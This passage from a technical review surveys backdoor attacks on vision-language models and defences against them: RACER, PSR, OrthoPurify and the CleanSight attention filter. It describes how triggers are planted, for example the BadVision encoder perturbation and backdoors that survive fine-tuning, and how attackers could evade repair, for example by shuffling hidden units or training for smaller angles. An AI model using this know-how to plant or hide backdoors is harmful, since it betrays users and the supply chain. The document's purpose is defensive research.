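Repair slightly reduces performance on clean inputs on average, but individual models can lose more. For Qwen2-VL with the Blended trigger and inserted content, VQA accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.5%. The test had only 300 questions, so some of that drop could be due to chance.

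After repair, Wei and colleagues measured inconsistency again in the two cases they had first examined. The deep-layer gap between the backdoored and clean models had mostly closed. This is weak evidence by itself, because RACER trains the model to reduce inconsistency. The CROW-style baseline's results are more informative. In both of those cases, it failed to remove the backdoor and left a clear gap. In a third case, the SIG trigger on LLaVA with inserted content, it cut the ASR from 93.6% to 8.0%, and the gap shrank too.

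### Which parts of RACER matter

Wei and colleagues started from the CROW-style baseline and added RACER's components. The table gives the remaining attack success rate (ASR), averaged over six attacks, first for inserted content and then for forced refusal.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROW-style baseline | 66.3 / 94.1 | 52.7 / 74.9 | 94.9 / 98.1 |
| With 20 search steps | 66.4 / 93.3 | 52.8 / 72.1 | 89.8 / 96.7 |
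| 20 steps and deep layers only | 64.4 / 89.8 | 50.0 / 70.1 | 87.3 / 97.9 |
| 20 steps and separate means | 63.5 / 90.9 | 46.4 / 45.1 | 55.5 / 86.8 |
| 20 steps, deep layers and separate means | 59.3 / 83.5 | 9.9 / 48.7 | 5.1 / 81.3 |
| The same with a higher text weight (RACER) | 6.4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 |

A longer search hardly helps. Using deep layers and separate means together nearly removes inserted content from the two Qwen models, but using either alone does not. Refusal backdoors remain in every row except the last, where a higher text weight reduces their rates from between 48.7% and 83.5% to about zero.

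The location of the trigger does not easily explain why raising the text weight worked. With equal weights, refusal backdoors on LLaVA had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 83.5%. The three image attacks must have averaged at least 67%, even if the three attacks with a word or sentence in the trigger succeeded every time. Raising the *text* weight reduced the ASR of the image attacks to zero as well. If an image trigger disturbed only visual tokens, putting more weight on the text tokens should not have removed the backdoor.

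One possible explanation is that the question comes after the image and the model starts its answer from the end of the prompt, so the decision to refuse may have to pass through the text tokens even when the trigger is in the image. Another is that the repair became stronger overall, since changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 1 and 4 raises their sum from 2 to 5 with $\alpha$ unchanged. CROW also needed a larger penalty for refusal backdoors, which fits the second explanation. Raising both weights together would separate the two explanations, but none of the ablations does this.

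Raising the text weight is not enough unless the penalty is also restricted to deep layers. When Wei and colleagues kept the higher text weight but applied the penalty to every layer, the average ASR over both goals was 44.2% on LLaVA, 12.6% on Qwen2-VL and 51.1% on Qwen2.5-VL. They point out that averaging over more layers weakens the penalty on each deep layer, but on LLaVA this reduces it by only about a third. Including shallow layers probably also changes the search for a perturbation, which can then raise the score by disturbing those layers, where these backdoors left little trace.

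### Choosing the settings without a trigger

For each model, Wei and colleagues chose by hand the text weight and the layer where the window starts. The window starts at layer 10 for LLaVA, 16 for Qwen2-VL and 14 for Qwen2.5-VL, and the text weight is 4 for LLaVA and 3 for the other two. They kept these values for all 12 backdoors on a model, which is fairer than tuning for each attack as CROW and NAD did. But they describe the values as balancing ASR and clean utility, and a defender without triggered inputs cannot measure ASR.

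The settings matter on LLaVA. Lowering the text weight from 4 to 3 raised the ASR for inserted content from 6.4% to 20.1%. Starting the window deeper than layer 10 also made the repair worse on LLaVA, while the Qwen models did about equally well with starts at layers 14, 16 and 20. Varying the number of search steps between 15 and 25 made little difference.

Clean utility is a poor guide for choosing the text weight. VQA accuracy falls gradually as the weight rises, so a defender who maximised accuracy would choose a low weight and keep the backdoor. Wei and colleagues suggest setting both values automatically from the model's inconsistency on clean inputs, but they have not tried it. Clean inputs do not activate the backdoor, so they may not contain the necessary information.

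A defender whose model is one of the three tested can reuse the published values. For any other model, a practical option is to plant known backdoors in a copy of the suspect model, find settings that remove them, and apply those settings to the original. The defender can measure ASR on the planted backdoors because their triggers are known. Planting a backdoor usually takes only a few hundred poisoned examples.

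Whether this works depends on how closely the planted backdoors resemble the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues provide some evidence from text-only models. They compared how the triggers of backdoors with the same goal change the model's internal activations. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two words. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style or sentence structure.

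They also used the similarity to repair models. They planted a backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model, then trained the model to respond normally to that trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the ASR of the unknown backdoor from 83.8% to 1.0% when its trigger was a nonsense word, from 92.9% to 7.1% for Shakespearean style, and from 77.8% to 2.0% for a sentence structure. However, the repair did not reliably remove a backdoor that caused jailbreaks when the planted backdoor inserted an insult.

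So a defender who tunes RACER this way should plant backdoors with several goals. In the ablations on Qwen2.5-VL, equal weights left only 5.1% for inserted content but 81.3% for forced refusal, so someone who had planted only the first kind might have stopped there. On LLaVA, inserted content was the harder goal to remove. This way of choosing settings is extrapolated from removing backdoors in text models, and the planted backdoors would also need image triggers.

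### Limits of the evidence

Wei and colleagues tested only 7B models. Model size could matter, but CROW's results show no clear trend. For a refusal trigger made of three separate phrases, CROW left an attack success rate of 2.4% on Llama-2-7B and 25.0% on the 13B version, but other refusal backdoors were easier to remove from the larger model.

Changing the model family may be riskier than changing the model size. CROW worked on Llama-2 and Mistral in its own paper but failed in other groups' tests on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are no larger. All the RACER results above come from its own paper, and those tests leave out TrojVLM, VLOOD, WaNet, ISSBA and jailbreak backdoors.

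It is also unclear whether a repaired model still refuses harmful requests. Wei and colleagues measured clean utility only by VQA and captioning. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Gemma, CROW raised the share of harmful responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between attacks. They also found that the internal direction that carries the backdoor overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, which may explain why removing a backdoor can weaken safety. When they deleted the backdoor direction from a Gemma model with an insult backdoor, harmful responses rose by 14.0 points.

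Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor direction while preserving four refusal directions, and in the same test harmful responses rose by 5.8 points. It edits the weights directly and needs neither fine-tuning nor the original weights. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate after repair was 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen3-4B, and benchmark performance fell by less than 1%. NEEDLE requires the defender to know the trigger, and Kim and colleagues tested it only on text models. RACER doesn't need the trigger, but its users should compare the model's answers to harmful requests before and after the repair.

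## Repairing a model with its original weights

RACER has to find the backdoor using only the suspect model. A defender who also has the original weights can subtract them from the received weights to get the update that fine-tuning made. If the original weights are clean, the backdoor must come from this update. Undoing the whole update would certainly remove the backdoor, but it would leave the defender with just the original public model. Two methods published in autumn 2026 try to undo only the harmful part. PSR, from Liu and colleagues, resets some of the connector's channels to their original values. OrthoPurify, from Yang and colleagues, removes a few directions from the update. The two papers share two authors, Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng, and use the same two main models, six attacks and target phrase, so they are not fully independent evidence.

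### The idea in text classifiers

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, first used original weights this way, on the small language model BERT. They kept a random share of the suspect weights and replaced the rest with the original ones:

$$w_{\text{mix}} = m \odot w_{\text{bd}} + (1-m) \odot w_{\text{pre}},$$

where every entry of $m$ is 0 or 1. They then fine-tuned the mixture on a small clean set. Word embeddings got separate treatment, because an attacker can hide a text backdoor in the embedding of the trigger word alone. Fine-mixing resets the 200 words whose embeddings changed most, relative to how common the words are.

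On three sentiment-classification tasks with seven attacks each, this repair cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to between 12% and 18% and lowered accuracy by about two points. Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning left the ASR near 100%. When the defender deliberately kept the weights that fine-tuning had changed most, the average ASR was higher, at 23% to 25%, presumably because the backdoor used some of those weights.

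The Fine-mixing paper also reports results for training the original model on 64 clean examples, without using the suspect model. Accuracy on the three tasks was 76.1%, 69.5% and 82.6%, compared with 89.5%, 91.6% and 93.6% for the repaired suspect model, so repair was worthwhile. The PSR and OrthoPurify papers lack this comparison. It would be especially useful for captioning, where much of the gain in CIDEr comes from learning COCO's short style, which a few dozen clean examples might teach.

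*Lethe* (2025) applies a related idea to larger text models. It fine-tunes the original weights on a small amount of clean data and merges the result with the suspect model.

### PSR: resetting fragile channels

PSR stands for Perturb-Select-Restore. It builds on the finding that small, deliberately harmful weight changes raise the clean loss more in a backdoored connector than in a clean one. PSR turns this fragility into a score for each output channel, which is one row of a weight matrix together with its bias. If $u_i$ is the output of channel $i$, PSR temporarily replaces it with

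$$\tilde{u}_i = \theta_i\,(1+\delta_i)\,u_i.$$

The score $\theta_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 1. The perturbation $\delta_i$ can be at most 0.016 in either direction. The model's own weights stay frozen while PSR works through these steps:

1. Hold the scores fixed and take two gradient steps to find the perturbation that most increases the loss on clean examples.
2. Hold the perturbation fixed and adjust the scores to reduce $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,0) + 0.006\sum_i \theta_i$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the clean set.
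3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times.
4. In each layer, take the 30% of channels with the lowest scores and copy their original weights and biases back. Discard the scores and perturbations.

The clean set has 256 examples. Both layers of LLaVA-1.5's connector have 4,096 output channels, so PSR resets 1,229 in each.

A short calculation suggests why fragile channels get low scores. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss rises as channel $i$'s output is scaled up. The worst perturbation has the same sign as $g_i$, so the gradient for the score becomes

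$$g_i(1+\delta_i) = g_i + 0.016\,|g_i|.$$

The extra term is never negative, so it can only lower the score, and it does so more for more sensitive channels. But it is only 1.6% as large as $g_i$. This calculation ignores how perturbing thousands of channels at once changes $g_i$, which could make the real effect larger. The last term in step 2 also lowers the score of any channel that clean examples don't need, which resembles Fine-Pruning's rule. Liu and colleagues did not run PSR with the perturbation set to zero, so it is unclear how much of PSR's success comes from fragility.

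Whatever the reason, PSR's choice of channels worked, leaving an ASR of at most 1.70% in all 24 settings, measured on 5,000 images for captioning. Resetting the same number of random channels left up to 68%, and resetting CLP's choice of channels left up to 45%. PSR had no such failures, but it was not the best method in every setting. Against the patch on LLaVA captioning, for example, it left 0.84%, while CLP's choice left 0.08%.

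Repair usually changed clean utility little. The largest loss was on the LLaVA model that VLOOD had poisoned for visual question answering (VQA), whose accuracy fell from 41.6% to 26.6%. That model was already so poor before repair that a user would probably have rejected it. Among the models that had worked well before repair, the largest loss was 4.7 CIDEr points, on Qwen3-VL poisoned with Blended.

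### How much to reset

Liu and colleagues varied the share of channels they reset from 10% to 50% on Qwen3-VL captioning. As the share rose, the ASR fell for all four attacks, and CIDEr declined gradually. At the recommended 30%, CIDEr was between 123.0 and 126.1. Resetting every channel lowered the ASR to 0% but also lowered CIDEr to 68.84, the public model's score.

A defender without the trigger can't plot the ASR curve, but a larger reset was always safer in these tests, so they can enlarge the reset until clean utility falls to the lowest level they will accept. RACER is harder to tune because none of its settings is known to be safe, whereas a full reset with PSR is safe if the original weights are clean and the attacker changed only the connector.

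Setting the same channels to zero also removed the backdoor but damaged captions much more than resetting the channels did. For the patch, CIDEr was 107.9 after zeroing and 124.4 after resetting.

### OrthoPurify: removing foreign directions

OrthoPurify builds on direction hijacking, Yang and colleagues' finding that a backdoor turns a few of the update's main directions away from the task. To find those directions, a defender needs to know what a clean update would look like. The defender can't train a full clean model without the supplier's data, but OrthoPurify needs only the clean update's directions, not its size, and a very short training run is enough to get them.

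For each weight matrix in the connector, the procedure is:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to get $\Delta W_{\text{bd}}$. Apply singular value decomposition and keep the ten leading input directions as the columns of $V_{\text{bd}}$.
2. Fine-tune the original model for eight gradient steps on 64 clean examples. Subtract the original weights again, and keep the ten leading directions of this reference update as $V_{\text{pb}}$.
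3. Decompose the product of the two sets,
$$V_{\text{bd}}^\top V_{\text{pb}} = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top,$$
which gives the principal angles between them.
4. For every angle above 50°, take the matching column of $V_{\text{bd}}P$. Collect these columns in a matrix $D$ and remove them from the update:
$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W_{\text{bd}}\,D D^\top.$$

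Here is a small invented example, with three inputs, two outputs and two leading directions instead of ten. Suppose the suspect's update is

$$\Delta W_{\text{bd}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.28 & 0.96 \\ 3 & -0.28 & -0.96 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its leading input directions are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.28, 0.96)$. Suppose the short clean run gives $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. Then

$$V_{\text{bd}}^\top V_{\text{pb}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix},$$

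so the angles are $\arccos 1 = 0°$ and $\arccos 0.28 \approx 74°$. The second direction is over the threshold. Projecting it out leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the trigger input $(0, 0, 1)$, the update used to add $(0.96, -0.96)$ to the output, and now it adds nothing. The output for an ordinary input such as $(1, 0.5, 0)$ changes only slightly, from $(3.14, 2.86)$ to $(3, 3)$.

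In the example, each row of the matrix contains half of the useful change and half of the backdoor. PSR would remove half of each by resetting one row, while OrthoPurify's projection separates them. The projection can do this only if the backdoor and the task use different directions.

Yang and colleagues checked the shortcut in step 2 against a model fully trained on clean data. After only two gradient steps, the directions it flagged had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those flagged by the full model. They explain this with an argument about averages. If each gradient is a common direction plus random noise, the noise averages out, and the error in the estimated directions after $T$ steps shrinks like

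$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}\,(\sigma_{10}-\sigma_{11})},$$

where $\sigma_{10}$ and $\sigma_{11}$ are the tenth and eleventh singular values of the average gradient. The argument needs a clear gap between those two values. It also treats the gradients as independent samples from one distribution, which is reasonable only near the start of training.

### Results

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all 24 main settings. Each test used 512 images, so a true rate of up to about 0.6% would still be consistent with a measured 0%. The table compares OrthoPurify with PSR on the worst ASR over the six attacks and the average clean utility.

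| Model and task | PSR: highest ASR left | PSR: clean utility before → after | OrthoPurify: highest ASR left | OrthoPurify: clean utility before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captioning (CIDEr) | 1.60% | 121.8 → 121.5 | 0% | 120.8 → 126.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, captioning (CIDEr) | 1.70% | 126.6 → 125.4 | 0% | 62.8 → 62.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQA (accuracy, %) | 1.40% | 68.8 → 66.6 | 0% | 72.2 → 71.3 |
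| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA (accuracy, %) | 0.62% | 75.1 → 75.5 | 0% | 84.1 → 83.5 |

These results are not directly comparable, because each team trained its own backdoored models. The problem is clearest in the Qwen3-VL captioning row, where Yang and colleagues' models scored about as well as the public model before any repair, so they had little captioning skill from fine-tuning to lose. Resetting the whole connector would also have given 0% ASR and, by Liu and colleagues' measurement, a CIDEr of about 69. For the model poisoned with VLOOD, this crude repair would have been far better than OrthoPurify, which preserved the damaged model's score of 25. The LLaVA and VQA results are better evidence that the projection keeps useful fine-tuning.

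Some models also lost more accuracy than the averages indicate. OrthoPurify lowered VQA accuracy by 8.8 points on the LLaVA model poisoned with VLOOD and by 4.3 points on the Qwen3-VL model with the patch.

OrthoPurify takes little compute. Against the patch trigger on LLaVA, it took 46 seconds on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning took 25 minutes on two of these cards and left the backdoor almost intact. PSR's 1,000 rounds involve about 4,000 forward and backward passes, so it must take considerably more compute than OrthoPurify's eight training steps.

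Most of the settings don't need precise tuning. In tests on LLaVA captioning with four attacks, eight clean examples were enough to reduce ASR to 0%, and any threshold from 30° to 70° gave the same result, though an attacker who knows the method can train for smaller angles. The number of directions matters more. With three leading directions instead of ten, several attacks kept a high ASR. Yang and colleagues advise a defender to start with ten and use fewer if clean utility drops. This is risky because the defender would see the utility recover but would not see whether the backdoor had returned.

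The control experiment on the patch showed that the choice of directions matters. When Yang and colleagues ran the same control on all six attacks, removing random directions from the leading ten, the averages were between 37% and 71%. These are much worse than the 13% average that Liu and colleagues got on LLaVA captioning by resetting random channels, probably because resetting 30% of the channels removes about 30% of the update, while the random directions held only 4% to 11% of its energy. A defender can remove a backdoor by removing a small, well-chosen part of the update, or by removing a large part at random, which the original weights make practical.

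### What the clean examples must cover

OrthoPurify treats a direction as suspicious if the clean reference lacks it. A legitimate skill that the clean examples don't exercise could therefore look like a backdoor. Yang and colleagues tested this by repairing captioning models with the wrong kind of clean data.

| Clean examples | Patch: CIDEr | TrojVLM: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 121.5 | 107.7 |
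| COCO captions (matching) | 125.9 | 130.1 |
| Flickr30k captions (other images) | 111.8 | 122.4 |
| COCO with captions cut to about four words | 112.0 | 121.2 |
| VQAv2 questions and short answers | 119.3 | 108.6 |

Repair worked even with mismatched data, and the ASR was 0% in every repaired model. Mismatched data did reduce utility compared with matching data, by up to 14 CIDEr points for the patch and 21 for TrojVLM. The models in these tests had learned only one task. A supplier might fine-tune a model on captions, charts and scanned documents together, and a defender whose clean set contains only captions could lose some of the model's performance on charts and documents. Neither paper tested such a model.

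The same concern applies to models that have no backdoor. OrthoPurify found directions to remove in all four clean models that Yang and colleagues tried. Three of the models improved, some only slightly, but LLaVA's VQA accuracy fell from 71.0% to 66.9%. Yang and colleagues call the degradation negligible and recommend the method as a routine precaution. But a four-point drop matters to users who care about VQA, and they should test the repaired model on their own task before replacing the one they received.

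Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, also point out that comparing a text model with its base to look for backdoors may turn up whatever the fine-tuning taught. They trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their measures ranked the trigger as highly in the controls as in the backdoored models. So a large angle or a fragile channel doesn't prove that the supplier planted a backdoor.

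### Backdoors outside the connector

Liu and colleagues tested PSR only on backdoors in the connector. OrthoPurify handles each weight matrix separately, so Yang and colleagues could also apply it to models in which the attacker had trained more of the weights. They tested it against the patch and TrojVLM attacks on captioning with LLaVA-1.5-7B. When the attacker had trained the vision encoder and connector together (324 million weights), or the entire model (7.06 billion), the ASR fell from 100% to 0% and CIDEr fell by at most two points. When the attacker had used LoRA, TrojVLM's ASR was still 1.56% after the repair (8 of 512 images).

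They also tested BadVision, a backdoor that exists only in the vision encoder, which Liu and Zhang (2025) describe in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. The attacker picks a target picture, such as a cat on a carpet, and searches for one faint perturbation, the trigger, that moves the clean encoder's features for any image towards those of the target. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker then trains the encoder to bring the features of triggered images closer still to the target's, with a second loss term that keeps the features of ordinary images the same and a third that makes the encoder ignore other perturbations. Afterwards, LLaVA describes any triggered photograph, and can answer follow-up questions about it, as if it showed the cat. Because LLaVA's developers use the encoder without changing it, a poisoned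 encoder affects every model built on it. Liu and Zhang moved theirs from the 7B to the 13B version of LLaVA with no further training, and the attack still worked every time.

OrthoPurify cut BadVision's attack success rate from 96.88% to 6.84%, and CIDEr rose from 121.1 to 123.1. An attack succeeds here if the caption mentions the main subject of the target picture, which happens by chance in 2.73% of cases. Part of the gap between 6.84% and 2.73% may not come from the backdoor. In Liu and Zhang's tests, a universal perturbation of the same strength made LLaVA describe the target for 21% of COCO images even with a clean encoder. Repairing the weights cannot remove this effect, because it also occurs with the original weights.

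If the supplier claims to have left the encoder unchanged, the defender can replace it with the public one. The projection is useful when the supplier had a legitimate reason to fine-tune the encoder.

All of these tests used image triggers, and PSR would normally miss a text backdoor because it repairs only the connector. OrthoPurify can also repair the language model, but Fine-mixing treats word embeddings separately, which suggests that removing a text backdoor may take more than the same projection. Kim and colleagues used projection to remove text backdoors without the original weights, but their method needs the trigger.

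### When the original weights are missing or unsafe

Many models are published without a stated origin. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on the Hugging Face hub had a tag naming a base model. Some of the others were trained from scratch or have their base named elsewhere, so the share with an unknown origin is smaller than 70%. Where a base is named, few people verify it. In the survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), users relied on metadata and reputation rather than technical inspection.

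Someone repairing a model could instead check its weights for evidence of which model it came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models have a common origin. The tests linked Llemma to its base model, Llama 2, even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. But two models that different people fine-tuned from the same ancestor are also related, so a positive result doesn't identify the exact starting point. For a multimodal model, a stronger check is to compare the parts that the supplier claims to have left frozen with the public files, which they should match exactly.

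Guessing the base weights, or doing without them, is a poor substitute for having them. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses the leading directions of the weight update to catch triggered prompts in text models. When the base weights were subtracted, the method detected the backdoors in all five test models perfectly. Without the subtraction, detection was still perfect for two models, but no better than chance for one.

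Even with the right base, the two sets of weights must be in the same order. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that an attacker can shuffle a layer's hidden units, along with the weights that take them as input, without changing what the model computes. The difference between the model's weights and the base's then becomes large in every direction. LLaVA's two-layer connector has 4,096 hidden units an attacker could shuffle. PSR would copy original channels into the wrong places, and OrthoPurify would compare directions that no longer correspond. A defender could notice the implausibly large update and match the units up again before subtracting, but neither the PSR paper nor the OrthoPurify paper covers this case.

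A backdoor already in the base is a more serious problem, because subtracting the base's weights cancels it out. PSR would restore any part of it that fine-tuning had weakened, and OrthoPurify would leave it alone. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) built backdoors of this kind in models that control robots from camera images and instructions. They put the backdoor in the vision and language components, which later fine-tuning changes 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle the robot's movements. After users had fine-tuned the models on clean data, the average ASR was still 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on real robots. A chat model has no movement components, so these figures may not apply to it, but any method that uses the base as a clean reference would miss such a backdoor.

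A defender who doubts the immediate base model can use an older release from a source they trust. The update then includes all the legitimate training since that release, so the short clean training run in OrthoPurify may no longer resemble the update. Neither paper tested how far back a defender can go.

The connector may have no clean original weights to restore. Someone who joins a public vision encoder to a public language model trains the connector from random values, so if the poisoned data was present at that stage, a clean trained version never existed. Resetting the connector's channels would only return them to random values. The defender can still try RACER, which needs no original weights, or train a new connector on trusted captions and then repeat the instruction tuning.

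## Filtering suspicious inputs while the model runs

A defender who cannot repair a model, or does not trust the repair, can still filter its inputs. The first filters were built for image classifiers, and most of them change the image's pixels. Filters for multimodal models mostly use the model's attention or test how it responds to a changed question.

### Filters from image classifiers

STRIP, from 2019, checks whether the model's output is suspiciously stable. The defender blends the incoming image with several clean images and runs the classifier on each mixture. The predicted label normally changes from one mixture to the next, but it stays the same if the image contains a trigger that survives the blending.

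*Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) compared the perplexity of a multimodal model's answers, because such a model has no fixed labels to compare. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. When each image was perturbed in five ways, the perplexity varied widely for clean images and stayed low for triggered ones. This separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for two attacks, AnyDoor and Shadowcast. But the test relies on the attacker's answer staying much the same whatever the image shows, so it is weak against another attack presented in *Phantasia*, in which the false answer changes with the image.

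Other filters try to destroy the trigger before the image reaches the model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, tested five of them on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with settings listed in the paper's appendix:

- Blurring mixes the image with a blurred copy of itself.
- Spatial transformation mirrors the image, shrinks it, pads it back to its original size and rotates it by a random angle of up to 126°.
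- BDMAE repeatedly hides 75% of the image and has a pretrained network fill in the gaps. It then replaces the areas where the restored version differs most from the original.
- SampDetox adds light noise and removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. It compares the result with the original to locate visible triggers, and repeats the process there with heavier noise.
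- ZIP degrades the image, for instance by blurring it, and uses a diffusion model to restore the lost content.

None of these needs access to the model or a clean set. Zhang and colleagues tested them against six attacks, each planted by tuning the connector on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The table gives averages over the six attacks and includes CleanSight, the filter they propose.

| Filter | VQA: ASR (%) | VQA: clean accuracy (%) | Captioning: ASR (%) | Captioning: clean CIDEr |
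|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 64.3 | 99.3 | 123.9 |
| Blurring | 99.6 | 54.0 | 96.6 | 121.4 |
| Spatial transformation | 92.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 | 111.6 |
| BDMAE | 92.4 | 37.0 | 80.2 | 102.7 |
| SampDetox | 97.5 | 64.4 | 83.6 | 121.2 |
| ZIP | 71.3 | 64.1 | 56.6 | 117.4 |
| CleanSight | 0.5 | 65.4 | 0.1 | 122.5 |

ZIP was the best pixel filter, mainly because it nearly stopped WaNet, the warping trigger, reducing its attack success rate to 7.0% on VQA and 5.9% on captioning. TrojVLM and VLOOD still succeeded between 86% and 95% of the time.

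Some of these filters also badly reduced performance on clean images. With the WaNet backdoor, blurring lowered VQA accuracy from 68.1% to 27.5%, and BDMAE lowered it to 5.7%. Zhang and colleagues investigated such drops and found that the model often gave the attacker's answer to clean images, apparently because the filter's distortion resembled the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor.

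### Altering attention instead of pixels

In each layer of a language model, every token takes in information from the tokens before it. Attention weights, which add up to 1, set how much it takes from each. Each layer has several parts, called heads, that compute separate sets of these weights in parallel. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads per layer.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of disturbing a backdoored model. One was spatial transformation of the image, at increasing strength. The other left the image intact and moved the attention on each visual token towards the average. If $\alpha_j$ is the attention on visual token $j$ and there are $N$ visual tokens, the altered value is

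$$\alpha'_j = (1-\lambda)\,\alpha_j + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha_k,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (all visual tokens get equal attention).

Transforming the image barely lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaVA, though it worked on a backdoored CLIP model. Flattening LLaVA's attention across the image tokens lowered the ASR quickly, and at $\lambda = 1$ the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger was still in the image. Flattening averages the attention without changing the total on the image, so the backdoor seems to depend on attention being concentrated on particular tokens.

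The difference in results between CLIP and LLaVA could come from the training as well as from the type of model, because the CLIP model was trained from scratch on poisoned data, while only LLaVA's connector was trained on such data.

Zhang and colleagues call the underlying pattern "attention stealing". In the middle layers of a multimodal model, text normally gets more attention than the image. On triggered inputs, the image got more attention than the text, and the visual tokens whose attention rose most were at the trigger's location. When they suppressed those tokens, the backdoor stopped working, which is better evidence of a causal role than the correlation alone.

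Two other papers report similar patterns. *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention concentrates on the trigger, mostly in the deeper layers. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image's share of attention rises when a patch trigger is present. The two papers share some authors, so their findings are not fully independent.

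### CleanSight

CleanSight uses attention stealing both to detect a triggered input and to neutralise it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it works as follows:

1. In layers 10, 11 and 12, take the attention weights of the latest token in the sequence. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, divide the attention on the visual tokens $\mathcal{V}$ by the attention on the user's prompt $\mathcal{P}$:
$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{V}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_j}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{P}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_j}.$$
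Three layers of 32 heads give 96 ratios.
2. In advance, compute the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each ratio on 200 clean examples.
3. Measure how far the new input's ratios $s_i$ are from the clean ones:
$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{96}\left(\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}.$$
4. Flag the input if $d$ exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances for the clean examples.
5. If it is flagged, find every visual token that gets more than a set amount of attention from any head in layer 12. Mask those tokens, so that they get almost no attention in later layers or while the model writes the rest of its answer.

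Here is one decision with invented numbers and only three heads. Suppose the 99th percentile of the clean distances is 3.4.

| Head | Clean mean | Standard deviation | Query A: ratio | Query A: deviations from mean | Query B: ratio | Query B: deviations from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.0 | 0.90 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 2.0 |

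For query A, the distance is $\sqrt{1 + 1 + 0.25} = 1.5$, so the model answers as usual. For query B, it is $\sqrt{1 + 16 + 4} \approx 4.6$, so CleanSight masks the tokens that receive too much attention before the model answers. Most of query B's distance comes from head 2. Averaging the heads first would weaken this signal, and Zhang and colleagues found that keeping them separate made detection more reliable.

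The distance ignores the sign of each deviation. If head 2 had a ratio of 0.10, it would also be four standard deviations from the mean, and CleanSight would flag the query even though the image received unusually little attention. A question much longer than those in the clean set could have this effect, because it puts more tokens in the denominator. The clean set should therefore resemble the queries the model will receive.

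Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight on LLaVA with two VQA and two captioning datasets. The attack success rate was at most 4.7% across the 24 settings, and TrojVLM was the hardest attack to stop on three of the four datasets. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, InstructBLIP-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, CleanSight reduced the success rate of the patch, Blended and ISSBA attacks to 0%. When the attacker had trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA instead of tuning the connector, the success rate with CleanSight was up to 5.1%. According to the appendix, CleanSight also reduced the rate to 0% on Qwen3-VL models from 2B to 32B and lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

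Clean utility held up well on average in the two datasets in the earlier table, but less well in the other two. On OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, accuracy for the VLOOD model fell from 66.5% to 53.3%. CleanSight doesn't change the answer to a query it doesn't flag, so a loss of 13 points means it flagged at least 13% of the clean questions, although its threshold is meant to flag only about 1%. On Flickr8k captioning, CIDEr for the VLOOD model fell from 104.2 to 85.9. A defender should measure the false alarm rate on fresh clean queries and not rely on the percentile used to set the threshold.

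A false alarm reduces accuracy somewhat, but the user still gets an answer. When Zhang and colleagues masked tokens for every clean VQAv2 input, accuracy fell by 9 to 14 points. They report that, with a good masking threshold, answers to triggered images were nearly as accurate as answers to clean ones. They attribute this to the model having already absorbed most of the image's content before layer 12.

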